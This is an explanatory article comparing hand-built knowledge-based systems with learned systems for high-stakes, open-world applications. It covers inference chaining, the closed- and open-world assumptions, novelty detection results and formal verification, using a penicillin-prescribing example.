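# Knowledge engineering as an alternative to machine learning in open-world, high-stakes applications

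## What is knowledge engineering, and what does "open world" mean?

Knowledge engineering is a way of building computer systems in which people write down what they know about a subject as explicit statements, and a program reasons from them to reach conclusions. In the 1980s it was a leading approach to practical artificial intelligence. Most current AI systems are learned systems, in which an algorithm adjusts many numerical parameters until the output fits a body of data, and nobody writes down the resulting behaviour.

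People remain interested in the older approach for applications where an error can kill or ruin someone. A learned system can fail without warning on a case its training data did not cover, whereas people can at least read a set of written rules before they rely on it.

The name goes back to 1968, when Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, described a chemistry program called DENDRAL to his colleague Donald Michie. Michie called the work "epistemological engineering". Feigenbaum recalls in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that he thought the phrase clever but unpronounceable and shortened it to "knowledge engineering".

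### The parts of a hand-built system

A hand-built system has two main parts. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an account of an early medical program, shows them in a diagram. The knowledge base stores facts and rules. A fact is a statement, such as "this patient's throat culture grew streptococcus", and a rule has the form "if A and B, then C". The inference engine is the program that applies the rules to the facts to derive conclusions.

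Because the if-then rules are separate from the inference engine, engineers can change the rules without touching the engine, as IEEE's *Knowledge Engineering* points out. They can also reuse the engine with a different set of rules. Feigenbaum's group built PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease, by taking an existing medical system and replacing its rules about infections with rules about lungs.

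People write the facts and rules of a knowledge base using an ontology, a fixed vocabulary of categories and relations. For a prescribing system, the categories might be patient, infection and drug, and the relations "has" and "is allergic to". An engineer cannot state a rule about something for which the ontology has no term, so choosing the vocabulary also determines what the system leaves out. *Propositional Definite Clauses*, a chapter section from a 2023 textbook, uses the wiring of a house as an example. The designer represents switches, circuit breakers and live wires but omits the voltage, because the reasoning about which lights are on is the same at 12 volts as at 120. That is sensible, but a designer who omits a detail is assuming that it will never matter. If it does, it is an unmodelled factor, often called an unknown unknown, which affects the outcome but has no representation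 in the system.

Most of the work in knowledge engineering is getting the knowledge out of the expert. PUFF had 55 rules, and according to Feigenbaum no medical textbook of the time contained them. Engineers extracted them from one lung specialist by going through 100 selected cases, adding rules and running further cases to see what went wrong. The gaps and inconsistencies they found sometimes surprised or frustrated him. The work took under 50 hours of his time and under 20 person-weeks of the engineers'. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with an expert's roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the team required. These figures measure agreement with a specialist on one laboratory's type of case, not how the patients fared or how the program would have handled a patient from outside that range.

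### A prescribing system in two rules

An invented example shows how the parts work together. Medically it is crude.

- **Rule 1.** If the throat culture grows streptococcus, the patient has a streptococcal infection.
- **Rule 2.** If the patient has a streptococcal infection and is not allergic to penicillin, recommend penicillin.

The knowledge base also holds two facts about one patient: the culture grew streptococcus, and the patient is not allergic to penicillin.

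Logicians would write Rule 2 as

recommend_penicillin ← strep_infection ∧ not_allergic

where the arrow means "if" and ∧ means "and". This is a definite clause, the simple kind of rule that the textbook section covers. Definite clauses allow no negated conditions, so "not_allergic" is a single unbroken name here, and somebody has to enter it as a fact in its own right. The name means something only to the people who read it. Nothing in the program connects "not_allergic" with "allergic", and a careless clerk could enter both.

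An inference engine can run the rules in two directions. Forward chaining goes from facts to conclusions. The engine starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds a fact, or the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are all in the set already, until it can add nothing more.

| Step | Added to the set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | culture_grows_strep | fact |
| 2 | not_allergic | fact |
| 3 | strep_infection | Rule 1, from step 1 |
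| 4 | recommend_penicillin | Rule 2, from steps 2 and 3 |

Backward chaining works from a question back to the facts needed to answer it. The engine keeps a list of goals, which are statements it still has to prove. It replaces a goal with the conditions of a rule that would prove it, and removes a goal when it finds a matching fact.

| Step | Still to prove | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | recommend_penicillin | the question |
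| 1 | strep_infection, not_allergic | Rule 2 |
| 2 | culture_grows_strep, not_allergic | Rule 1 |
| 3 | not_allergic | first goal is a fact |
| 4 | nothing | second goal is a fact; the answer is yes |

Both methods give the same answer, but they differ in how much computation they need. Forward chaining derives everything that follows from the knowledge base, whether or not it is relevant to the question. It uses each clause at most once, so with suitable indexing its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the knowledge base. Backward chaining considers only the facts and rules relevant to the question, but it may prove the same thing several times. It can also run forever if two rules lead back to each other and the program doesn't check for loops.

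Backward chaining also suits a consultation. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* summarizes the procedure of the medical program MYCIN in a few lines. As a last resort, when the program has neither a fact nor a rule for a goal, it asks the user. If the allergy entry were missing, the program would ask the doctor about allergies at step 3, when the answer was needed.

For definite clauses, forward chaining is provably sound and complete, meaning that every conclusion it derives follows logically from the knowledge base and that it derives every statement that follows. Backward chaining has the same guarantees in theory, but a program that follows one line of search to the end before trying another can get stuck in a loop. Soundness is a strong property, but it does not ensure that the knowledge base describes the patient correctly, which depends on whoever filled it in. If the laboratory swapped two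 samples, the engine will recommend penicillin for the wrong person even though every step of its reasoning is valid.

### How a learned system differs

Van Harmelen and ten Teije (2019), in *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, describe the difference between reasoning and learning systems as one between deduction and induction. A reasoning system starts from a general theory T and derives a particular conclusion φ, written T ⊢ φ. A learning system starts from particular observations φ₁, …, φₙ and searches for a theory T from which each of them follows.

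In the prescribing case, T is the pair of rules and φ is the advice for one patient. A machine-learning system would instead learn from thousands of old records of symptoms, test results and the drugs that doctors chose. Its T would typically be a long list of fitted numbers. The system might well learn that doctors avoid penicillin in allergic patients, if the records included enough of them, but its T would contain no written rule that a pharmacist could check.

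The boundary between the two approaches is not sharp. Some learning methods produce readable rules, and some systems mix the two. Van Harmelen and ten Teije classify AlphaGo, the program that beat a world-class Go player in 2016, as a mixture because it feeds learned judgements about board positions into a classical search procedure. Systems that combine learned components with explicit symbolic reasoning are now called neurosymbolic systems.

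### Two meanings of "open world"

The phrase "open world" has two meanings, and confusing them makes hand-built systems look safer than they are.

In one sense, an open world is a setting where things occur that a system's designers did not foresee or represent. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, give the example of a program that sorts medical images by disease. When a new disease appears, an ordinary classifier assigns the image to one of the diseases it already has labels for. Opponents can also create novelty on purpose, as when people found unusual encircling attacks that defeat strong Go programs. Holder and colleagues say that a system in such a setting must detect the change and adapt to it quickly, with little experience and without its developers retraining it.

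The other meaning comes from logic and concerns what a program should conclude when information is missing. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement the program cannot derive from the knowledge base is false. Under the open-world assumption, a statement is unknown if the program can derive neither it nor its negation. If the engineer drops the separate "not_allergic" entry and records only known allergies, a patient's record may contain nothing about allergies. Under the closed-world assumption, the program then treats the patient as not allergic and recommends penicillin. Under the open-world assumption, one of Rule 2's conditions is not established, so the program recommends nothing. The closed-world assumption is dangerous for allergies but natural for a railway timetable, because a train that is not listed does not run.

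The open-world assumption does not equip a system for an open world, because it helps only with missing information that the ontology has terms for. Suppose a patient's record is complete, with a positive culture and a confirmed absence of allergy, but a refrigerator failed overnight and spoiled the hospital's penicillin. The ontology has no term for storage, so there is no missing value to mark as unknown, and the system makes the same recommendation under the open-world and closed-world assumptions.

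### What makes an application high-stakes

*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) classifies applications as high-stakes or low-stakes by the consequences of error. Advertising and film recommendations are low-stakes because a mistake does little harm and people can easily correct it. An application is high-stakes if a mistake could kill people or cause catastrophic damage to finances or infrastructure. Dietterich's examples are self-driving cars, surgical robots, automated share trading, control of the power grid and autonomous weapons. Prescribing drugs is clearly high-stakes too.

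In some of these applications, a machine's errors are worse than the same errors made by a person. Trading programs act too fast for anyone to check each trade, and a flaw in one military robot may be present in every robot of the same model.

High stakes and an open world do not always go together. A program that identifies wildlife in photographs will eventually be given a photograph of a species it has no label for, but this does little harm. A railway interlocking, which stops signals from sending two trains onto the same track, is high-stakes, but its designers can describe its setting almost completely, so hand-written logic has an obvious appeal. The hard cases, such as medicine and road traffic, are both high-stakes and open-world.

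Could one simply write a complete model and close the world? Dietterich argues that nobody can list every precondition or every consequence of an action. He adds that for learned systems completeness would not even be desirable. As a rough rule, the error rate of a learned system rises with the complexity of the model and falls with the amount of training data:

error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size

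A model of everything would be so complex that it would need an enormous amount of data. The first argument applies to both hand-built and learned systems.

### From expert systems to learning, and back

DENDRAL, the program behind the 1968 conversation, dates from the mid-1960s. It inferred the structure of unknown organic compounds from the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments. Its builders became convinced that a program's performance depends mainly on how much knowledge it contains about its subject and only slightly on how clever its inference method is. MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics, grew out of this work in the 1970s. Programs of this type became known as expert systems. They were meant to match specialists on complex problems, in a form that people could understand and extend.

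Businesses then adopted expert systems. In 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using XCON, a system that chose the components for customers' orders. XCON grew to about 2,500 rules and by 1986 had processed 80,000 orders, saving an estimated $25 million a year. By the end of the decade, several hundred large expert systems and several thousand small ones were in use.

Forecasters had predicted a $4 billion market for expert systems, but Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, reports that it turned out an order of magnitude smaller. Gill also traced a group of commercial systems from a 1987 catalogue by telephone. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse, while about a third were thriving. The abandoned systems had usually met their technical and economic goals. They fell out of use because users did not accept them, developers left, companies changed their priorities, or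 nobody managed the transition from development to maintenance.

In the Computer History Museum's *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (2018), industry veterans gave similar reasons, citing management, revenue models, missing standards and the complexity of the systems themselves. They had some interest in blaming the business side, but Gill's survey supports their account. Still, two of his causes look only partly managerial. When a collection of rules becomes a burden after its authors leave, the problem comes with the method. The technique survived inside other products, such as the "business rules" software that companies use to encode their policies, and a few large projects continued, notably Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense.

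Meanwhile, from about 1980, applications such as diagnosis pushed the field from pure logic towards probability, according to Dietterich. Neural networks, which learn from data, then improved rapidly at tasks that people do easily but cannot explain, such as recognising objects and speech, for which no expert could have written the rules. In a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, the share of images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 6.7 percent in 2014. Google's speech recogniser got 23 percent of words wrong in 2013 and 8 percent in 2015.

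Those successes moved learned systems towards the high-stakes uses on Dietterich's list, but the systems still had their weaknesses. By 2019, work on combining learning with explicit knowledge had risen sharply, according to van Harmelen and ten Teije. Researchers wanted to combine the two because each seemed strong where the other was weak. Learned systems need a lot of data and are hard to inspect, while knowledge bases are readable but expensive to build.

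Both of their lists, however, include brittleness, which is abrupt failure just outside the conditions a system was built for. A learned system may change its answer after a slight change in the input, and a rule-based system handles exceptions and noisy data poorly. The learned prescriber makes mistakes on a patient unlike any in its records, and the two-rule prescriber makes mistakes on the night the refrigerator breaks down. Does writing knowledge down avoid this kind of failure, or does it change the cause from missing data to a missing rule?

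## Why might hand-built knowledge be safer than a learned system?

Hand-built knowledge might be safer because learned systems often give confident answers when they have no basis for them. For example, an image classifier may label a new disease as one it was trained to recognize.

### Why a classifier cannot answer "none of these"

Dietterich encountered the problem in work on river insects. The US Environmental Protection Agency monitors streams by surveying the stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies that live in them, and identifying the specimens takes experts a long time. His team at Oregon State University trained a vision system to do it, using images of 54 groups of insects from the Pacific Northwest. The system was about 90 percent accurate on new images of those groups. But a net sample from a stream also contains leaves, twigs, worms and other insects. The system had learned to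 assign every possible image to one of the 54 groups, so it would have labelled every twig as an insect.

In today's neural networks, the same thing happens in the last step of the calculation. The network computes a raw score ℓₖ for each category k and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The probabilities of the known categories always add up to 1, which leaves nothing for "something else". Converting raw scores to probabilities also loses information, because only the differences between the scores count. With two categories, raw scores of 8 and 2 give the first category a probability of 99.8 percent, and so do scores of 1 and −5, even though the lower pair may come from an image in which the network detected almost nothing familiar.

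Dietterich's group tried to catch novel objects by rejecting any input on which the classifier's confidence was low. The equal error rate was above 20 percent, meaning that at the threshold where the two kinds of mistake were equally common, the system rejected more than one in five images of insects it had learned and accepted more than one in five images of novel objects as insects. Dietterich considered this unacceptable.

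The group also tried putting a separate detector in front of the classifier. The detector gives each input x an anomaly score A(x), which measures how unlike the training examples it is, and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold τ. They trained a detector on the letters A and B, then tested it on the whole alphabet. It did better than a rule based on the classifier's confidence, but to miss fewer than 5 percent of the new letters, it had to reject 50 percent of the As and Bs. At that rate, a hospital's diagnostic program would send half of its routine cases back to a doctor.

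### Novelty detection since 2017

These remedies fall short because, as Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) write in *Learning and the Unknown*, "uncertain is not unknown". A classifier should be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a familiar insect, but it may be confident about a new species that closely resembles a familiar one.

Dietterich (2024) reviews experiments on novelty detection in *AI in Open Worlds*, a conference talk on progress since his earlier paper. The usual measure in this field is the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen novel item a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In one experiment with 80 known and 20 novel kinds of object, two detectors that measured distances between the network's internal features scored 0.51 and 0.44. A simpler method, which takes the network's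 highest raw score and treats a low value as a sign of novelty, scored 0.72. Across the experiments he reviews, this method ranges from 0.73 to 0.91.

His explanation is that the network detects the absence of familiar features, not the presence of unfamiliar ones. It may flag an elephant as novel because the head doesn't match anything it has learned, but the trunk and tusks play no part in that decision. A network that has already learned elephants would treat one with wings as ordinary, and it could wrongly flag a familiar animal half hidden behind a tree.

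*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual detectors measure either uncertainty or distance from the training examples, neither of which is the same as novelty. It reports that larger models and more data do not remove this mismatch.

Yet results on insects, where Dietterich's group got stuck, have improved a great deal. In *Open-Insect*, Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) compared 38 methods on photographs of moths from three regions. Unknown species from the same region as the known ones were the hardest to detect, since they tend to be close relatives, but the best method in each region still had an AUROC above 0.85. The classifier's highest probability remained hard to beat, even though it is a crude measure that discards so much information. For a more realistic test, they collected 197 images on Barro Colorado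 Island in Panama, covering 133 species absent from the training set, of which 59 are probably new to science.

*CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.961 on those island images and an error rate of 16.1 percent at a 95 percent detection rate. If Tan and colleagues count novel species as the cases to detect, as Chen and colleagues do, their system catches 95 percent of the novel images but also rejects 16.1 percent of the known ones. The comparable rejection rate in the letter test was 50 percent. The tasks differ, so the two figures don't measure progress exactly, but the newer task looks harder and the result is better.

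A person may still need to check its results. Chen and colleagues' test set for the region has 18,163 images of known species. Rejecting 16.1 percent of them would produce about 2,900 false alarms, compared with 187 correct detections, so about one alarm in 17 would be for a new species.

Much of the improvement also came from people who knew what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. Tan and colleagues trained their system on extra images of other species as stand-ins for the unknown ones. When Chen and colleagues replaced such stand-ins with generic photographs in one of their methods, its AUROC on unknown local moths fell from 0.90 to 0.85. A moth specialist can choose sensible stand-ins, but it is less clear how a carmaker would represent everything that might turn up on a road.

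General-purpose models can decline to answer in words, which should help, but they don't always do so when they should. *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models that accept both images and text by showing them insect photographs and telling them to answer "Unknown" when unsure. The models correctly held back on 55 to 88 percent of the images of rare, unfamiliar species. But Claude 3 Opus, one of the models with the top score of 88 percent, never named a species for the familiar insects either, so its holding back did not help distinguish unfamiliar insects from familiar ones. GPT-4.1 named a species for 61 percent of the familiar insects and failed to hold back on 45 percent of the unfamiliar ones. The species names were nearly always wrong even for familiar insects, so more caution would have been justified throughout.

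Language models, which are learned systems that produce text, have a similar problem with unanswerable questions. In one example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an owner whose dog is prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give her, but doesn't state the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and found that larger models were hardly better than small ones at declining to answer. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced the rate of correct abstention by 24 percent on average. The models often invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer, sometimes after expressing doubt while working it out. On one set of medical questions, they almost never abstained when they should have.

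*Answering the Unanswerable* supports the idea that the doubt exists but does not reach the answer.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. If so, the fault comes from training, and developers might be able to correct it. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the size of the problem today is uncertain.

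In a hand-built system, the rule for answering the owner's question would set the dose at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. An engine that chains backward from the dose would find the weight missing and, like MYCIN, prompt the user for it. It has no way to make one up. This advantage depends on an engineer having included weight in the rule.

### Reasoning that people can trace

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) makes a general case for explicit knowledge. Lenat led the common-sense project Cyc, so he was defending his life's work. The paper lists 16 capabilities that an AI system should have before anyone trusts it where errors could do serious harm. The first is explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "why is that?" until the answers reach basic facts, and each fact should come with a record of its source.

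Their worked example concerns a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The program has six rules of thumb, among them that people love their children, that the achievements of people you love make you happy, and that happy people smile. In logic, the rule about love is

∀x ∀y (person(x) ∧ parent(x, y) → loves(x, y))

where ∀ means "for every" and → means "implies". In words, every person loves each of their children. The program assumes the opposite of what it wants to show, namely that the person is not smiling, and combines this with the rules. A daughter is a child, so the person loves her. A first step is an achievement, and the person saw it, so the person is happy and therefore smiling. This contradicts the assumption, so the assumption must be false. The chain of steps is also the explanation, and anyone who disagrees with the conclusion can point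 to the rule they reject.

Lenat and Marcus contrast this with the case of a doctor who asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer. ChatGPT cited an article that did not exist, although the journal and the researchers it named were real.

A traceable argument can still be wrong. A system might conclude that a father is smiling because his daughter is taking her first step, but he probably isn't if she is stepping towards an open staircase. Every rule in the chain is reasonable and the derivation is valid, but nobody wrote a rule about staircases. Lenat and Marcus accept this, and call the result a strong argument rather than a proof because its premises are only usually true.

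They also acknowledge that long chains are riskier. If each rule holds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six rules in the example hold together 94 percent of the time, but a hundred such rules do so only 37 percent of the time. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. The conclusion of such an argument may be true for other reasons, but the argument alone would be weak support for a medical decision.

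Reading one argument is also easier than reading a whole knowledge base and predicting what it will conclude. Lenat and Marcus describe a Spaniard named Fred who lives in Vitoria. Cyc has a rule that most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, and a reviewer who found only that rule would expect Cyc to conclude that Fred does too. But Cyc also has a rule that most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque, and it gives priority to the more specific rule. To predict the answer, the reviewer has to find both rules and know which one takes priority. XCON's 2,500 rules form more than three million pairs, and nobody can check that many by eye.

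Experts can also inspect some learned systems, because some learning methods produce short lists of rules or small decision trees from data. Given enough hospital records, such a method might produce the rule "if the patient came from the allergy clinic, do not prescribe penicillin". A pharmacist could see that the clinic is only a stand-in for the allergy and correct the rule. This takes less expert time than writing every rule from scratch, so if inspection were the only benefit of knowledge engineering, readable learned models would often be preferable, at least for problems that a short list of rules can handle. However, these models still depend on what the records contain, and the records may contain few examples of rare dangers.

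### Changing one belief and recognising gaps

Explicit knowledge should also be easier to correct. Lenat and Marcus want a system to revise its earlier conclusions when new information arrives and, in critical applications, to notify people when it retracts an answer. Suppose a hospital learns that a batch of allergy tests was faulty. In a hand-built system, an engineer can withdraw those results and use the stored chains of reasoning to find every recommendation that relied on them. In a neural network, the same information may be spread over millions of parameters, and retraining can change unrelated behaviour. Lenat and Marcus cite a finding that language models' performance on tasks such as recognising prime numbers was unstable from month to month.

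Changing a rule can have side effects too, because other rules may depend on it. When a developer adds a rule to Cyc, a tool shows them any existing knowledge that seems to contradict it. Often both statements are right but apply in different settings, such as different years, and the developer then records the setting for each. The tool can't identify knowledge that is missing from the system.

Eight of the 16 requirements bear directly on an open world.

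| Requirement | What the system must do | Why it matters in an open world |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Derive what follows, and separate "cannot conclude P" from "P is false" | A gap in the record does not become a denial |
| Induction | Generalise from a few cases | A first specimen gives some idea of what the next will be like |
| Abduction | Infer the best explanation of an observation | An odd observation leads to a hypothesis |
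| Theory of mind | Model what other people know, and its own abilities | It can ask a question or hand the case over |
| Defeasibility | Revise conclusions when new information arrives | Early mistakes need not persist |
| Contexts | Keep track of where and when a statement holds | A rule for one setting is not applied in another |
| Meta-knowledge | Know the sources and limits of its own knowledge | It does not present a guess as a finding |
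| Breadth | Draw on wide background knowledge | Fewer things fall outside the model |

The other eight, including speed, explicit ethics and the handling of phrases such as "she believes that", matter about as much in a closed setting as in an open one.

Meta-knowledge comes closest to solving the problem of the twig. A system with meta-knowledge could report that it has information on a drug's usual dose but not on its effect in pregnancy, though only if it has terms for pregnancy and for the effect. A system could meet all eight requirements and still fail to register something for which its ontology has no term. In his 2024 talk, Dietterich classes reasoning programs with a fixed vocabulary as closed-world designs, alongside trained classifiers. Both can represent only the part of the world that their task seemed to need.

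Learned systems now have the advantage in breadth. Dietterich thinks foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current chatbots, can represent nearly everything their designers know about, though what they have learned may be unreliable. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, and they don't criticize language models for lack of breadth. Choosing a hand-built system over a learned one in 2023 therefore meant accepting much narrower coverage to get a system that could account for what it knew.

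### Writing down rare dangers

People can write a rule about a danger before it has ever happened, whereas a learned system needs examples. Cummings writes in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021) that an image classifier may need tens of thousands of examples to recognise a tiger. Carmakers won't collect that many photographs of tigers on motorways, but an engineer can write a one-line rule that the car must stop for any animal in its path. That rule covers tigers, as long as the car can detect that an animal is there.

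The same holds in medicine. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 100,000, a set of 10,000 records will probably contain no case of it, and no learning method can find the danger in those records. A pharmacist who knows the drug's chemistry can write the warning anyway. I find no good reply to this from the side of pure learning,

 a defender of neural networks might admit, except that a language model can learn the warning from the textbook in which the pharmacist's colleagues wrote it down. Even then, the warning exists because a person stated it explicitly.

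Safety engineers already use hand-built knowledge. In the procedure Dietterich outlines, they describe the conditions in which a machine will operate, list the known hazards, and put a margin of safety around each. The controller then has to keep the machine outside those margins. For an automated car, one margin might be two metres between the car and any pedestrian.

His own example shows how this can fail. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. The car's log shows that the distance never fell below two metres, so the system records no problem, although only the pedestrian's reflexes prevented an accident. He adds that designers who cut cost and weight tend to push a design towards the edge of what the listed hazards allow, which leaves it robust against those hazards but fragile against any others.

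Cummings describes a crash with a similar cause. A lorry was backing up slowly in front of a driverless shuttle, and the lorry driver expected the vehicle behind to back up too, as a human driver would. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse, so the two collided. Cummings argues from this case that learned perception is not enough without reasoning from experience and expectation. That may be right, but the case also counts against hand-written rules, because nobody had thought to write the one the shuttle needed.

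### Checking consequences by proof

Engineers can sometimes prove that a set of rules will never produce a particular bad result. They use a satisfiability solver, a program that finds a combination of true and false values that meets a set of logical conditions, or proves that none exists. According to Dietterich, solvers could handle problems a thousand times larger in 2010 than in 1998 in the same amount of time, and engineers now use them widely to verify hardware and software.

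The two-rule prescribing system is small enough to show the method. Only Rule 2 can recommend penicillin, so the engine recommends it exactly when both of the rule's conditions hold:

recommend_penicillin ↔ strep_infection ∧ not_allergic

The safety requirement is that the system never recommends penicillin to a patient whose record says "allergic". To check it, an engineer asks the solver for a counterexample, a record for which "recommend_penicillin" and "allergic" are both true. Three entries matter here, namely the positive culture, "allergic" and "not_allergic", and each can be present or absent, which makes eight possible records. The solver finds one that breaks the requirement, the record in which all three are present. This is the careless clerk's mistake, and the engineer adds a condition that forbids it:

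¬(allergic ∧ not_allergic)

where ¬ means "not". The solver now reports that no counterexample exists. The result covers every record that the system can accept, including ones that no patient has ever had. A hospital that tested the program on past patients would have caught the error only if some clerk had already made it.

Comparable guarantees are harder to get for learned systems. In his 2024 talk, Dietterich lists verifying learned models as a direction for future research. For instance, he would like to prove that a model's output changes smoothly with its input and that its stated uncertainty is correct.

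With this method, engineers can prove only the requirements they can state. The solver cannot check whether the system will recommend spoiled penicillin, because the ontology has no term for storage. Engineers can add the term and a rule about it so that the solver can check this too, but someone must first realize that storage matters.

### Deliberate attacks

Small changes that a person would ignore can make a learned vision system misread an image. Cummings describes an experiment in which four black and white stickers on a stop sign made a vision algorithm read it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. In another, researchers made an algorithm mislabel an image by changing a single pixel.

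An inference engine works from discrete facts, so an attacker can't subtly alter its input as they could the pixels of an image. A patient's record either lists an allergy or doesn't, and no slight change to that entry would look the same to a nurse but mean something else to the program. A misspelt drug name comes close, but a form with fixed options prevents that. If the facts come from a camera, though, stickers that fool an image classifier are just as effective.

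People who want to defeat a hand-built system look for what it leaves out. Suppose a bank's program holds any transfer above $10,000 for review but has no rule that adds up transfers. A thief who has got into an account can send $9,000 twice without review, even though every fact in the knowledge base is true and every step of the reasoning is valid. Readable rules help the thief, who can study a leaked copy and use a solver to find a sequence of transfers that passes. The bank can run the same search first, but only for the kinds of theft it knows how to describe.

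## Can a knowledge base tell "false" from "not known"?

A knowledge base can distinguish "false" from "not known" only where people have recorded what is false or declared its records on a subject complete. If a patient's file lists no allergy, the engine can't determine whether the patient has none or nobody asked. The engineer has to choose a rule for interpreting missing entries, and in the prescribing system that rule determines which patients get penicillin.

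### The closed-world assumption

Raymond Reiter, in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), illustrates the problem with four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. The database lists who teaches whom:

teach(a, A), teach(a, B), teach(b, B), teach(c, C)

If asked who does not teach B, most people would answer c and d. In ordinary logic, the query returns no names, because nothing in the database implies that c or d does not teach B. To get the expected answer, someone would have to enter the eight negative facts as well. That is impractical in a real database, since an airline would have to list every pair of cities that each flight does not connect.

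The closed-world assumption supplies the negative facts by a general rule. A ground atom is a simple statement about named things, such as teach(c, B). For every ground atom A that the knowledge base K does not entail, the assumption adds the negation of A:

CWA(K) = K ∪ { ¬A : A is a ground atom and K ⊬ A }

where ⊬ means "does not entail". From the enlarged set it follows that c and d do not teach B. The program never has to write the enlarged set out. Reiter proves that, as long as the enlarged set is consistent, it can answer the positive question "who teaches B?" in the ordinary way and subtract the result from the list of teachers.

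This works only if the list is complete. Reiter writes that the convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", and he thought most applications met this condition. That is plausible for his examples, flights and parts inventories. An airline, for example, can keep a complete list of its flights because it decides which ones exist. A hospital's allergy records may be incomplete because patients can have allergies that the hospital doesn't know about.

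### How closing the world can produce a contradiction

Suppose the knowledge base contains a single statement, that a or b has some property P:

P(a) ∨ P(b)

where ∨ means "or". This does not entail P(a), since b might be the one with the property, so the closed-world assumption adds ¬P(a). It does not entail P(b) either, so the assumption adds ¬P(b). The knowledge base now implies that at least one of the two has the property and that neither does. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including a recommendation of penicillin for anyone.

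The prescribing system would become inconsistent if an engineer added the statement that every patient is either "allergic" or "not_allergic". For a patient with a blank file, neither atom follows from the knowledge base, so the closed-world assumption adds the negation of both, which contradicts the engineer's statement.

Reiter also proves that closing the world never makes a consistent Horn knowledge base inconsistent. In a Horn knowledge base, each statement, written as a list of alternatives, has at most one alternative without a negation sign. Definite clauses meet this condition, so the original two-rule system stays consistent. "Allergic or not_allergic" has two such alternatives, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem rules out only contradictions, so if a hospital keeps careless allergy records, closing them gives a consistent knowledge base that contains false statements.

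### Negation as failure

Many engines apply the closed-world assumption while they search. To establish "not A", the engine tries to prove A, and if every attempt fails, it accepts "not A". This is negation as failure, and the programming language Prolog uses it. Rule 2 of the prescribing system becomes

recommend_penicillin ← strep_infection ∧ not allergic

where "not" means that the engine failed to find a proof. The clerk no longer has to enter "not_allergic" and so can't enter both terms by mistake.

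The engine has to attempt a proof, not just look for an entry, because a fact can follow from the rules without being listed. Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, describes a travel program that assumes a person lives in Palo Alto unless it has other information. If a file names the person's employer but no home town, a rule that people live where their employer is would supply that information. In the hospital, a file might list a reaction to amoxicillin, which is a kind of penicillin. A search for the entry "allergic to penicillin" would find nothing, but an engine with a rule about amoxicillin can derive the allergy.

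The attempt to prove a statement also has to end. With definite clauses and a fixed list of patients and drugs, a carefully written engine always finishes. In richer logics, Reiter notes, there may be no algorithm that can establish that a statement is unprovable. Engineers then set a time limit, and if the program treats "no proof within five minutes" as "false", it may clear a patient for penicillin only because the search ran out of time.

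Even in a closed world, explicit negative knowledge still has one use, which is catching mistakes in the data. Reiter imagines toy blocks on a table, with block C2 supporting block C3. Suppose someone mistakenly enters that C3 supports C2. The program can answer every question about the blocks without the rule that two blocks never support each other, but it needs that rule to detect the error.

### Leaving the world open, wholly or in part

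Under the open-world assumption, the engine can answer "false" only when someone has entered a negative fact or a rule that implies one.

This caution suits knowledge bases that people assemble from whatever sources they have. Nickel, Murphy and colleagues (2015) note in *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* that Freebase, a large collection of facts built partly by volunteers, had no place of birth for 71 percent of the people in it, although its design required one. Under the closed-world assumption, those missing entries would mean that these people had no place of birth.

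Local closure is a compromise in which the engineer declares some relations complete and leaves the others open. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, give the procedure for a statement A:

1. If the engine can derive A from the facts and rules, A is true.
2. Otherwise, if the knowledge base contains an explicit negation of A, A is false.
3. Otherwise, A is false if its relation is on the list of complete relations, and unknown if it is not.

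An empty list gives the open-world assumption, and a list of every relation gives the closed-world assumption. A hospital could reasonably close "occupies a bed", because nobody gets a bed without an entry, and leave "allergic" open. Closing a relation makes a claim about how the staff keep their records, and the engine cannot check that claim.

### The choice for 10,000 patients

A hypothetical hospital illustrates the drawbacks of these rules. It has 10,000 patients with streptococcal infections, 1,000 of whom are allergic to penicillin. The files list 850 of these allergies and omit the other 150. No file states that a patient is not allergic, because clerks record only the problems patients have.

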